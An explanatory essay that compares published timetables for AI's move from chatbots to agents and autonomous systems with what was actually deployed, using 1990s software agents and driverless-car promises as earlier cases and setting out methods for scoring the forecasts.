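# Forecasts of AI's progress from chatbots to agents to autonomous systems, compared with what was deployed

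## What are the stages, and when has one arrived?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within months chatbots had become the best-known form of artificial intelligence. Just over two years later Altman (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, said that more than 300 million people used ChatGPT each week. Since 2023 AI companies, market analysts and independent forecasters have published timetables for what they expect to follow chatbots. The usual sequence goes from chatbots to "agents" that carry out tasks, then to groups of agents working together, and then to systems that do research or run an organisation with nobody directing them. Some timetables give a year for each stage, while others give only the order.

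The dates matter for planning. Gartner (2025), a firm that advises businesses on technology, told software executives in August that they had three to six months to set a strategy for agents or risk falling behind their rivals.

Forecasts of when agents will arrive are hard to check, mainly because people define "agent" differently. Two people can agree about every product on sale in 2025 and still disagree about whether agents arrived that year, if one calls any program that clicks a button an agent and the other reserves the word for something that could do an intern's job.

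### One trip, six kinds of system

Take someone in Leeds who wants four nights in Lisbon in May for under £900.

A chatbot is an AI system that answers in conversation and takes no action outside it. For example, a traveller who asks a chatbot about Lisbon gets a list of neighbourhoods and typical fares, but has to make the booking themselves.

An assistant helps with a task while the user directs each step. On an airline's website, for example, a traveller tells it to show Friday flights, then to sort them by price, then to fill in the passenger form. The assistant stops working when the instructions stop. Gartner also distinguishes assistants from agents on this basis, saying that assistants depend on human input and do not operate independently. It calls the practice of labelling assistants as agents "agentwashing".

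A reasoning model is a language model, the type of AI behind all the products here, that its makers have trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Amazon describes such a model as one that can break a complex problem into steps and show its "chain of thought" on the way to a solution. Diane Penn of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, happened to use travel to explain the point: as The American Bazaar reported, she contrasted asking Claude the time, which should take it no time at all, with asking for a two-week trip to Italy that allows for the weather in late March. For Lisbon, a reasoning model might work out that the cheapest flight lands after the last metro, add a taxi, find the total over £900 and start again with another flight. It still books nothing. (It is also an odd rung on a ladder of products, since the same model can sit inside a chatbot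 or an agent.)

An agent pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with software tools, and it chooses the steps itself. The traveller gives it the dates and the budget. The agent opens a browser, searches, compares options, fills in the forms and perhaps stops to ask for a card number. OpenAI used a similar example when it announced ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The top of the announcement page showed an animation of the product booking a trip on Expedia, according to *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reviews its own record.

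In a multi-agent system, several agents divide a task, exchange messages or check one another's work. For example, one agent might look for flights and another for hotels, while a third adds up the bill and tells the hotel agent to search again if the total exceeds £900.

An autonomous system carries out a whole job for long periods without a person approving its steps. For example, it could manage all the travel for a firm with 200 employees. It would book every trip, and when an airline cancelled a flight, it would rebook the traveler and claim the refund. The finance director would read a summary once a month.

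Autonomy depends on how much a system does without human checks, not on how many agents it has, though multi-agent and autonomous systems are easy to confuse. One agent that nobody checks for a month would count as autonomous. Three agents that each stop for approval before every payment are a multi-agent system, but they are far from autonomous. Most of what companies sell as agents also falls well short of autonomy. Anthropic studied how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, and found a clear division of labour in which people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it.

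### Four timetables

OpenAI's list of five levels is the best known. The company first presented it only to its own staff, at a meeting on 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg reported it two days later. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* reproduced the wording of OpenAI's document: level 1 is chatbots, level 2 "reasoners" with human-level problem-solving, level 3 agents, level 4 "innovators" that can aid in invention, and level 5 AI that can do the work of an organisation. OpenAI's leaders told staff that they were at level 1 and on the cusp of level 2. Goldman (2024) wrote in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that a system counts as a reasoner if it does basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools.

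Two published definitions of level 3 differ widely. The document defines it as "systems that can take actions", which would include a program that sends one email. Bloomberg's fuller account, as PYMNTS relayed it, describes agents that can spend several days acting on a user's behalf. People can therefore claim or deny that level 3 has arrived by choosing the definition that suits them. OpenAI also described the scheme as a work in progress.

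The levels have no dates, but executives made separate forecasts. The Decoder noted that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, expected PhD-level AI in a year and a half, while Mustafa Suleyman, who ran Microsoft's AI business, thought reliable agents would have to wait for GPT-6, two model generations away. Suleyman's forecast can't be converted into months because a model generation has no fixed length. The levels also don't have to arrive in order under OpenAI's definitions. A haulage company can operate without employing anyone who could pass a doctoral exam, so in principle AI could do some kinds of level 5 work before it reaches level 2. Google DeepMind's researchers had avoided this problem a year earlier by ranking systems by performance, from "emerging" through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman", regardless of product type.

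Anthropic published its sequence in February 2025 as a picture at the end of a product announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*. Marketing AI Institute's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3.7 Sonnet* gives the wording. In 2024 Claude assists, helping people do their current work better. In 2025 it collaborates, doing "hours of independent work for you". In 2027 it pioneers, finding solutions that would have taken teams years. The sequence has no stage for 2026. Claude Code, launched that day, was more modest than the 2025 stage. In early testing it had finished, in one pass, tasks that would take a person 45 minutes or more, and Anthropic stressed that it kept the user "in the loop at every step".

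Four months later, Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* described three consecutive years in one sentence each. In August 2025, Gartner set out five stages for business software only.

| Timetable | Stages, in order | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's five levels, July 2024 | Chatbots; reasoners; agents; innovators; organisations | None |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Claude assists; collaborates; pioneers | 2024; 2025; 2027 |
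| Altman, June 2025 | Agents that do real cognitive work; systems that figure out novel insights; robots that do tasks in the real world | 2025 ("has seen"); 2026 ("will likely see"); 2027 ("may see") |
| Gartner, August 2025 | Assistants in most business applications; task-specific agents in 40% of them; agents with different skills combined in a third of agent projects; networks of agents across applications, with a third of user experiences moved to agent front ends; at least half of knowledge workers with new skills to use, govern or create agents | End of 2025; 2026; 2027; 2028; 2029 |

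OpenAI's list puts the stages in order without dating them, while the other three give years. Some of those years were hardly forecasts, because Anthropic published its list after its 2024 stage had ended, and Altman wrote his entry for 2025 in the past tense.

Only Gartner put a number on every stage after the first. The numbers are shares of different things, first applications, then agent projects, then user experiences, and finally human workers, so they don't form a single rising trend. For 2026, Gartner forecast in its headline that 40% of applications would have agents, but in its description of the stage it wrote "up to 40%", which a result of 6% would satisfy.

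### Where the dates came from

Forecasters have produced dates in five main ways. Company leaders work from plans. Axios' *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025) reported that Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said on 21 January 2025 that this would be the year of ChatGPT "doing things in the real world for you". OpenAI released such a product two days later. Analysts publish planning assumptions, which are round percentages by year that clients can use in budgeting. Gartner's announcement gives no calculation for its percentages. Scenario writers describe a chain of events, as the AI Futures Project did in *AI 2027*, a story of AI progress from 2025 through 2027 that it published in April 2025. Other forecasters extrapolate past trends in quantities such as a company's revenue or the length of task a model can finish. Surveys gather many people's estimates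 and report the median. The AI Digest did this with 421 people's predictions for 2025, and Epoch AI, a research group, later analysed the results.

The forecasting methods overlap. Many of the AI Digest's respondents based their revenue forecasts on the assumption that sales would keep doubling or tripling each year, so the survey was partly a measure of trend extrapolation. Weil's forecast is a special case, because someone who knows on Tuesday what his company will ship on Thursday can predict the release very accurately without knowing much about whether anybody will use it.

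### Four tests of "agents in 2025"

A stage can count as reached when someone has demonstrated it, when a company has released it, when many people use it, or when it works reliably without supervision. Each test is harder to meet than the one before. Whether agents arrived in 2025, as Weil and Altman forecast, depends heavily on which test is used. Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce.

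If a demonstration is enough to count as arrival, the forecast had come true before either man made it. Axios (2025) recounted that Anthropic released a "computer use" feature in October 2024 and that Google followed in December with Project Mariner, which completes tasks in the Chrome browser. Demonstration is a poor test here because a forecast of something that has already happened is uninformative.

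If release marks a stage's arrival, agents arrived on 23 January 2025, when OpenAI released Operator. It opens its own browser, clicks and types, and can make a restaurant reservation. Weil's examples two days earlier had been filling out forms and getting restaurant reservations, so he was right almost immediately. However, OpenAI offered Operator only as a "research preview" to subscribers in the United States who paid $200 a month. If arrival requires availability to the general public, the date is later.

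Adoption of agents varied by type of work, and agents that write software did well. The AI Futures Project's review cites a statement of 2 September 2025 that Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year, with usage up more than tenfold in three months. The same review concludes that general-purpose agents, such as those that book trips, struggled to find widespread use. Gartner estimated in August 2025 that fewer than 5% of business applications included task-specific agents. Axios later described businesses in 2025 as hesitant to hand much work to models that were still prone to mistakes. Neither Altman nor Weil specified how much use would count as "widely used".

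The forecast was wrong about how reliably agents would work without supervision. A year after Altman's post, the writer Cal Newport judged in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that none of what it predicted had happened. In one of his examples, ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes trying and failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who uses coding agents himself, said in October 2025 that agents "just don't work" and that fixing them would take about a decade, as Fortune (2025) reported.

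Karpathy's remark surprised the programmer Simon Willison, who had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only the day before. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Willison (2025) attributed the disagreement to different definitions of "agent". Karpathy meant something like an employee or an intern, while Willison meant a model that runs software tools in a loop. Willison agreed that agents able to replace people were not coming in 2025, but held that good coding agents were "here already".

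Altman's "join the workforce" forecast seems closer to the test of use by companies, with some effect on their output, than to the strictest test, reliability without supervision. The phrase alone suggests the strictest test, but a month later he described the software agent he expected as a junior co-worker that would eventually handle most tasks of up to a couple of days and would "require lots of human supervision and direction". OpenAI's own level 3, in the version that includes several days of independent action, is much closer to the strictest test.

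### How to score a forecast

The simplest method is to grade each forecast as a hit or a miss. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, makes about ten checkable predictions each year and grades them the next. By 2026 it had graded 69, with 33 hits, 23 misses and 13 "partials", where the direction was right but a specific condition failed. The success rate is 48% if only hits count and 57% if partials get half credit. The gap is much wider for the predictions made in 2025, where two hits, five partials and three misses give either 20% or 45%. The authors grade their own predictions and advise readers to be suspicious of the partials.

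Scoring forecasts as hits or misses is also harsh on those whose only error is expecting something too soon. In 2023 the report predicted that some group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. The report marked this prediction as a miss in 2024, but it came true soon after.

Measuring the error in months avoids this problem. *AI 2027* forecast that a leading AI company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, so the forecast was about four months early. The drawback is that the error can't be measured until the event happens. Until then, the scorer knows only that the error is at least as long as the time since the forecast date.

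The pace ratio is the actual speed of progress divided by the predicted speed, so 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted. In the valuation example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. The rise from there took two months in the scenario and six in reality, a ratio of about 0.33. Describing this as a four-month delay makes the error sound smaller than describing it as progress at a third of the predicted speed.

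A forecast's remaining dates can also be adjusted for the pace of progress so far. The AI Futures Project estimated that progress on the measurable predictions in its scenario, *AI 2027*, was at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, AI advances from fully automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, during 2027, which began 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become about 32, so this advance would start in late 2027 and, by the same calculation, end in mid-2029. This assumes that the pace stays constant, but the group expects it to fall as growth in computing power slows. The 65% is an average across categories, while a plain average of the fifteen individual predictions gives 75%, partly because seven of them concern computing power.

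Forecasts that come with a probability allow a fourth method, the Brier score. The scorer writes 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtracts that from the probability and squares the result. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible; someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25. Two of the AI Digest's questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of the risks from its models during 2025, first for cybersecurity and then for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI lists the median forecasts as 60% and 30%, and both events happened:

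- Cybersecurity: (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16
- Weapons: (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49

The average is 0.325. A third question, on how far models can act on their own, had a median of 65% and also came out "yes", which lowers the average to about 0.26. That is slightly worse than answering 50% each time, even though the median was on the correct side of 50% for two of the three questions. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by. A fourth question, on persuasion, has no score because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework during the year. Forecasters say a question "resolves" when a stated rule settles it, and a question can fail to resolve if the thing it refers to disappears.

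None of these methods can properly grade a forecast that says "may". Altman wrote that in 2025 "we may see" agents join the workforce. If "may" means 30% and no agents arrive, the Brier score is 0.09, which is very good. If it means 70%, the score is 0.49, which is bad. If agents do arrive, the scores are reversed. The grade therefore depends on the probability the reader chooses. Hit-or-miss grading doesn't solve the problem, because a strict grader could never mark "may" as wrong. Newport quoted the full sentence but still treated it as a bold prediction that had failed. The blogger thezvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, was more careful with the June 2025 sequence, calling it bold "modulo the 'may'".

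The rest of Altman's sentence is no easier to judge. The "first" agents could mean as few as two, and companies do not report whether their output has "materially" changed. A version that could be scored would give, for example, a 70% probability that by 31 December 2025 OpenAI will sell to any adult in the United States an agent that completes eight out of ten ordinary hotel bookings with no help beyond payment details. Company leaders rarely write forecasts this specific. In June 2025, with half the year left, Altman judged his own forecast met, but the standard had changed from agents that alter the output of companies to "agents that can do real cognitive work".

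## How did earlier forecasts of software agents, chatbots and driverless cars turn out?

The idea of a software agent that books a trip is about thirty years older than OpenAI's Operator. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) opened *Intelligent Agents*, a survey of the field, with three future scenarios. In one, a conference accepts a researcher's paper, and a "personal digital assistant" finds, unprompted, the cheapest and most convenient way to get there. Wooldridge and Jennings added that they did not claim such systems were just around the corner. Market analysts were bolder and gave a date of 2000.

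Later forecasters predicted dates for talking assistants, chatbots that would replace apps, and driverless cars. Nearly all of those dates have passed too, so the forecasts can be checked.

### Software agents by 2000

The technical case for agents came largely from Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*, her 1994 paper, described the usual way of working with computers, called direct manipulation, in which people started every task themselves and monitored everything that happened. Maes expected news, mail and entertainment to move onto computers and a growing share of users to be untrained, so she concluded that this way of working would have to change. She expected software to become a personal assistant that learned its job from its user and from other users' agents. By 1995 she was convinced that better interfaces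 would not be enough and that agents were the only solution to the complexity of the online world.

Maes's group had working prototypes. *Software Agents* (Jennings and Wooldridge, 1996) describes one called NEWT, which a user trained to pick interesting articles out of online discussion groups. In a 1995 interview in the Elon University archive, Maes said she expected one of her projects, an agent that handled email, to become a product within two years.

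The analysts' forecasts were much broader. Jennings and Wooldridge reported that Janca (1995), writing for BIS Strategic Decisions, claimed that "by the year 2000 every significant application will have some form of agent functionality". Guilfoyle and Warner (1994), writing for the consultancy Ovum, estimated that agent-related markets in the United States and Europe could be worth £1.2 billion by 2000. Wooldridge and Jennings reported that Ovum predicted $3.5 billion worldwide. *Applying Agent Technology*, by Jennings and Wooldridge, cited a British market researcher who expected worldwide sales to rise from $37 million in 1994 to $2.6 billion in 2000.

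That last forecast implies that sales would double every year, growing seventyfold in six years. The totals differ partly because the forecasts covered different regions, and probably also because forecasters disagreed about what counts as an agent. Jennings and Wooldridge gave no calculation for the figures they repeated. They thought agents caused excitement because the idea of software as a capable assistant is easy to grasp and makes computers accessible to non-specialists. They also warned that people were hyping agents "to a dangerously high level".

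One researcher wrote something close to a staged timetable. *Some General Issues and the Future of Agents*, part of a 1996 overview by Hyacinth Nwana of British Telecommunications (BT), has three periods:

- In the short term, basic agents that filter mail or schedule meetings.
- In three to five years, so between 1999 and 2001, agents with limited but real jobs in office workflow, air traffic management or telephone networks, and some restricted buying and selling on a user's behalf.
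- After more than seven years, so from about 2003, agents that learn, collaborate and negotiate.

Nwana also predicted that many vendors would call products agents when they were not. Some were already selling disk compressors as "compression agents". Gartner complained about the same practice 29 years later, calling it "agentwashing". Guilfoyle, whose report had helped start the excitement about agents, warned in 1995 that customers might read about smart agents doing half their work and then receive some if-then rules for routing messages.

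### The disappointed review

Three years into this timetable, Nwana reviewed the field again with a BT colleague. In *A Perspective on Software Agents Research*, Nwana and Ndumu (1999) called their assessment of progress in multi-agent systems "a rather gloomy one". They found hardly any such systems in real use. The exceptions they named, such as an air traffic control system on trial at Sydney airport, had started from an actual problem.

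To explain the lack of progress they used a trip from a town outside London to a city on the American East Coast. The traveller's agent would negotiate with the agents of airlines, hotels and car rental firms. It would have to get past six obstacles:

1. It has to find the services. Internet addresses change, and in 1999 people still maintained the directories largely by hand.
2. It has to exchange messages with them in a common language. Web pages mixed the useful data with formatting meant for human eyes, so developers wrote programs to scrape the data out, and when a page changed its layout the agent had to learn it again.
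3. Both sides have to mean the same thing by the same words. "First leg" has a clear meaning in a travel itinerary and may mean something else elsewhere. Computer scientists call an agreed set of such definitions an ontology.
4. Somebody has to connect the agent to old databases whose designers never expected outside visitors.
5. The agent has to plan, for example by booking the flight before it thinks about taxis.
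6. It has to watch for trouble, such as an airport strike, and change the plan.

Nwana and Ndumu thought researchers were coping well with the fifth obstacle, mostly by using methods from before 1994, but neglecting most of the others. The ontology problem worried them most. They pointed out how hard it would be to get even the car industry to agree on standard definitions for selling cars. Meanwhile, academics were publishing increasingly mathematical papers about agents' beliefs and intentions without trying to solve a real problem.

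Maes's personal assistants did no better in the review. To give useful advice on an operating system, for example, an agent would need to know the system, its user, the usual mistakes and some ways of teaching. Nwana and Ndumu judged that nobody had achieved this even in a demonstration. Building a model of the user was hardly worthwhile for simple tasks, and complicated tasks needed a far deeper model than anyone could build. Nwana and Ndumu mentioned Microsoft's animated paper clip, which they found annoying most of the time. In their account, researchers had quietly replaced the strong claim with a weaker one, that an agent could use a profile of the user to recommend films, books or CDs. The weaker claim held up, and such recommendations became an ordinary part of online shopping, but they fall far short of taking over someone's work.

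The revenue forecasts are hard to check. A year before the deadline, Nwana and Ndumu could not work out how much money companies were making from agents, because companies mostly used them to enhance other services. Most of the start-ups were losing money, and many products were just search engines that queried other search engines. The total for 2000 could still have reached £1.2 billion if an analyst had generously counted a great deal of ordinary software, but it is very unlikely that a recognisable agent industry of that size existed.

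Janca's forecast has the same weakness, because "some form of agent functionality" could describe a mail filter. On a stricter reading he was wrong. *On agent-based software engineering* (Jennings, 2000) placed agents firmly with the early adopters, the stage between pioneers and the mainstream. In CORDIS's *Where now for agent-based computing*, the computer scientist Michael Luck argues more generously that agent software did spread through industry, but that larger systems absorbed it and people stopped recognising it as agents. He is probably partly right, but if unrecognised agents count as success, nobody can ever show that the forecast failed.

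### Assistants that talk

*Intelligent Software*, a 1995 article in *Scientific American*, also predicted that users would talk or gesture to agents, which would appear on the screen as living characters with facial expressions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made similar predictions, with dates, in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He wrote that by 2009 people would often make routine purchases and reservations by dealing with a "virtual personality". By 2019 they would mostly communicate with computers through speech and gestures, and a simulated person would take part in most transactions. To make these predictions, he extrapolated the exponential growth in the computing power that a dollar buys, then judged what that much power would make possible.

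Kurzweil judged the book's predictions more accurate than outside volunteers did. In 2010 he reviewed his predictions for 2009 and counted 127 of 147 (86%) as correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, gave the 2009 predictions to volunteers, who found roughly half of them true. When he repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019, the volunteers rated most of them false. These totals cover every subject in the book, from computer displays to medicine, so they are only weak evidence of how well it predicted assistants.

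The assistant predictions were too early, though how early depends on what counts as fulfilling them. Apple released Siri, a spoken assistant for the iPhone, in October 2011, so a mass-market product of roughly the right kind came about two years late. But people used Siri for weather reports and timers, and in 2019 they were still booking flights by tapping on a screen. Open-ended spoken conversation with a computer became a consumer product only in 2023, when OpenAI added voice to ChatGPT. Computing power grew roughly as Kurzweil expected. The weak step in his method was using that growth to predict when people would change their habits.

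### Bots instead of apps

Gartner's best-known forecast about automated service also dates from 2011. Gartner predicted that by 2020 customers would manage 85% of their relationship with a company without dealing with a human. Sellers of chatbots have quoted this for years as a forecast about chatbots, although it doesn't mention them. Checking a bank balance online would count too, so the forecast may well have come true with chatbots contributing very little.

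In 2016 Gartner predicted that by 2020 people would do 30% of their web browsing without a screen, and that the average person would have more conversations with bots than with their spouse. In 2020 people still browsed the web overwhelmingly on screens. The forecast about spouses is difficult to grade because it is unclear whether asking a kitchen speaker to set a timer counts as a conversation.

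That spring Microsoft and Facebook had both told software developers to prepare for bots. In March 2016 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, presented bots as the successors to apps. Two weeks later Facebook opened its Messenger service to bots made by other companies, and Mark Zuckerberg showed how a customer could order flowers by sending a message. The reasoning was sensible, since people had grown tired of installing new apps but spent hours a day in messaging services, where a business could reach them with nothing to install. But the plan also depended on bots understanding customers, and most bots of 2016 followed scripts or matched keywords. It was quicker to choose flowers from a page of pictures with a button under each.

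Facebook had already been testing a more ambitious assistant, called M, since August 2015. M could book a restaurant or ring a company to complain because Facebook employed people to do whatever the software could not. The software was meant to learn from the staff and gradually replace them, but it never learned enough, and Facebook closed M in January 2018 after offering it to roughly 2,000 people in California. To those people M must have looked like a working agent. Someone judging by demonstrations would say it had arrived in 2015, although it never worked without supervision.

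Apps survived. ChatGPT itself reaches many of its users as an app.

### The six levels of driving

Forecasts about driverless cars are easier to compare than forecasts about agents, because the industry agreed fairly early on a scale that grades a car by how much of the driving a person still has to do. SAE International, an engineering standards body, published the scale in 2014.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
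|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Watches the road the whole time |
| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | May look away, but takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives within a set area and in suitable weather, and stops safely if it can't go on | Nothing, within those limits |
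| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | Nothing |

Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, went straight to level 4 instead of moving up one level at a time, as the numbering might lead people to expect. In about 2012 it let employees try a system that drove on motorways while they supervised. Cameras in the cars filmed them looking at their phones, putting on make-up and, in one case, sleeping at motorway speed. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, described the footage to reporters in 2017. People became less attentive as the system improved, and someone who has stopped watching the road needs time to understand what is happening before taking the wheel. Level 3 depends on that handover. Google dropped the feature and worked on level 4 cars, which would never need their passengers to drive.

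Tesla instead sold level 2 systems to ordinary drivers and promised that software updates would make the same cars driverless.

### What the companies promised

Carmakers and technology companies made most of their promises about driverless cars with specific target dates between 2016 and 2019. Since 2017, the roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept a chart of twenty such predictions by senior executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that none of those had come true, on time or late.

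He chose the twenty himself, so the chart isn't a random sample of what the industry expected. But the best-known promises of the period fit the pattern, and so does one recent promise.

| Promise | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ford (2016): a car for ride services with no steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | Ford never launched it, and closed its self-driving venture in 2022 |
| Musk (2016): a Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Tesla did not make the drive that year |
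| Waymo and Jaguar (2018): up to 20,000 driverless Jaguars | About 2022 | Waymo had 1,500 in May 2025 |
| Musk (2019): more than a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | None |
| Musk (October 2025): 500 robotaxis in Austin | End of 2025 | By November the plan was to double a fleet of about 30 |

Tesla's forecast of a million robotaxis within a year depended on software. The company had already sold hundreds of thousands of cars that it thought had all the necessary equipment, so a single update could in principle have converted them overnight. Without that update, none of them became robotaxis that year, and the forecast was off by the full million.

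The Austin promise was far off even though it covered only two or three months. Tesla would have had to add 470 cars to grow the fleet from 30 to 500, and the smaller plan, to double the fleet, called for only 30 more. The pace ratio would have been about 0.06 if Tesla had carried out even the smaller plan, and Brooks found no confirmation that it had. Musk had also wanted the robotaxi service to reach six more metropolitan areas by the end of the year, including Phoenix, Miami and Dallas, but it was operating in none of them. In Austin, an employee sat in the front passenger seat. According to reports in mid-December, some cars there were driving with no monitor on board, but the cars that carried paying customers still had one.

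### What the robotaxis do

Driverless taxis work well enough that people in several American cities use them routinely. Cruise, owned by General Motors, was the first to run a regular service in the centre of a major city, San Francisco. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and Cruise was not open about what happened. General Motors suspended the service that year and wound up the company in December 2024.

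Waymo took over the lead. At the start of 2026 it operated in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Brooks cites an August 2025 estimate that it had 1,836 cars, including 800 in San Francisco and 36 in Atlanta, and he puts its annualised revenue at about $350 million. Waymo added Austin and Atlanta in 2025, as it had promised, and for 2026 it promised to double its number of cities by adding Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. Brooks thought it had a good chance of doing so. Waymo was wildly optimistic about the size of its fleet several years ahead, but reliable about which cities it would enter in the next twelve months.

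Amazon's Zoox was a distant second. It ran cars without steering wheels in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco and gave free rides to people who had applied.

All of these services need people. When a Waymo car meets something it can't interpret, it sends a request to a control centre, where a member of staff looks through its cameras and tells it what to do. Brooks describes a possible example from outside his house in San Francisco. A delivery lorry stood on the steep street with a nine-foot load sticking out beyond its side, and an empty Waymo came down the hill and tried three times to squeeze past. He walked towards it until it backed away. It eventually turned and drove back up, with pauses that made him think a person was guiding it. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 to close a door that a passenger has left open.

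On 20 December 2025, a widespread power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm this. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Waiting cars blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended the service. It later said it would give the cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

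### How good is Brooks's scorecard?

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a table of dated predictions about cars, robots and spaceflight, and he has graded them every January since. Most are in the form "no earlier than" a given year, some are "by" a given year, and a few are "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. Many readers in 2018 thought he was very pessimistic. Eight years later he concluded that he had done pretty well and had been, if anything, a little too optimistic. His record is valuable because very few forecasters publish dates in advance and then review them every year, but there are some problems with how he grades his predictions.

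The most serious one concerns his prediction about taxis. In 2018 he wrote that a driverless taxi service in a major American city that picks up and drops off passengers wherever they like would come no earlier than 2032. By January 2025 he accepted that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", so he appears to have been about eight years too pessimistic. He did not mark the prediction as wrong, because people help the cars from a distance. That month he also added a category to his scheme, "hemming and hawing", for cases where something appears to have happened but people are helping behind the scenes.

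He has a case, because in 2018 most people took "self-driving" to mean that nobody would control the car in any way, and the commercial point was to stop paying for human labour. He says that people believe the cars need help every few miles, and that the companies don't publish the figure. If that's right, Waymo has moved part of the driver's job to an office. But his prediction did not mention remote help, and the SAE standard distinguishes between remote driving and remote advice. A car that receives only advice can still be at level 4. Passengers can now cross the city in a car with nobody in the driver's seat, which is a driverless taxi service by the tests of release and use. The prediction should probably count as a miss by those tests, but it remains open by the test of reliability without supervision.

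The phrase "no earlier than" also makes it easy to score well. Someone who gave 2050 as the earliest date for every invention would almost never be wrong, but their forecasts wouldn't help anyone plan. Brooks doesn't always treat these dates as lower limits. He predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027. The share was still about 10% in late 2025, so the prediction looks safe, yet he calls himself "way too optimistic" about it. This suggests that he was thinking of 2027 as a rough forecast. If so, he should treat 2032 as a rough forecast too.

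Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023 and that somebody had already written the key paper. That prediction turned out strikingly well, though he says he had no idea the next big thing would be language models. In mid-2026, Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, retired the long tables because few dates remained and many of the technologies had gone in directions nobody expected. He will still review the subjects each January.

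### How today's agents compare

In each case, an early system did something impressive. NEWT could pick out news articles, M could book a table, and Google's cars could drive on motorways by 2012. Forecasters then allowed far too little time between the demonstration and general use. Brooks argues that research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change move at different speeds, and that people go wrong when they mistake the speed of one for that of another. Kurzweil's extrapolation from computing power is an example of this mistake.

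When the original goal proved too hard, companies and researchers tended to keep the name and change the product. Software agents were meant to watch over a user's work, but became tools for recommending CDs. Self-driving cars were expected to be family-owned, but now operate as taxis in certain cities. Altman's change of standard for agents between January and June 2025 looks similar.

Language-model agents have one large advantage over the agents of the 1990s, which is that they can read pages written for people. Nwana and Ndumu thought the most fundamental obstacle was that programs could not read such pages, or understand one another without agreed definitions. A language model can interpret "first leg" from context and can usually still use an airline's website after a redesign, so an entire industry doesn't have to adopt a standard first. One of the tasks that the two reviewers set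 for a really useful agent in 1999 was to compile a report on the recent results of six competitors from internet sources, for no more than £400 in access fees. AI research tools now produce such reports in minutes, although someone still has to check them. The remaining obstacles are nearer the bottom of the 1999 list and include carrying a plan through and noticing when something has gone wrong.

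Agents also reach customers much faster than robotaxis do. Waymo has to buy cars, train local emergency services and enter one city at a time, whereas OpenAI can release an agent to a whole country in an afternoon. Most mistakes by software agents also do less harm. A programmer can test an agent's code and throw it away if it fails, so a coding agent can be useful even if it is wrong fairly often, whereas a car with that record couldn't be allowed on the road. For both reasons, people will probably start using agents sooner than the long delay with driverless cars would suggest, and the early success of coding agents fits that view. Agents that spend a customer's money are more like driverless cars, because some of their mistakes, such as booking a non-refundable flight on the wrong date, are hard to undo.

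Driverless cars are a better guide to when agents will work without supervision. Waymo had been carrying passengers without a driver for years before the San Francisco power cut, but during the outage its cars still had to wait for remote staff to respond.

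## Did reasoning models and agents appear when AI companies said they would?

Reasoning models came almost exactly when OpenAI expected them. In July 2024 its leaders told staff that the company was on the cusp of "reasoners", the second of its five levels. It released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September and its first agent four months later. OpenAI forecast the release of both stages well. AI companies were much worse at forecasting what agents would change, and Apple and Amazon were also late with their releases.

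### How executives forecast

Company leaders know about work that nobody outside has seen. When Altman wrote in January 2025 that agents might join the workforce that year, OpenAI was about to release one, and HR Grapevine's *OpenAI CEO* (2025) reported that it was expected later that month. In 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, dated the first three levels in remarks reported by TelecomTalk: chatbots in 2023, reasoning in 2024 and agents in 2025. The first two dates were already in the past when she spoke.

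Insiders' forecasts aren't always too bold. In June 2024, Murati forecast that PhD-level AI was about a year and a half away. Three months later, about fifteen months ahead of her date, OpenAI reported that o1 had outscored people with doctorates on a set of hard science questions. But OpenAI warned that a model could outscore scientists on such a test without matching them in other ways.

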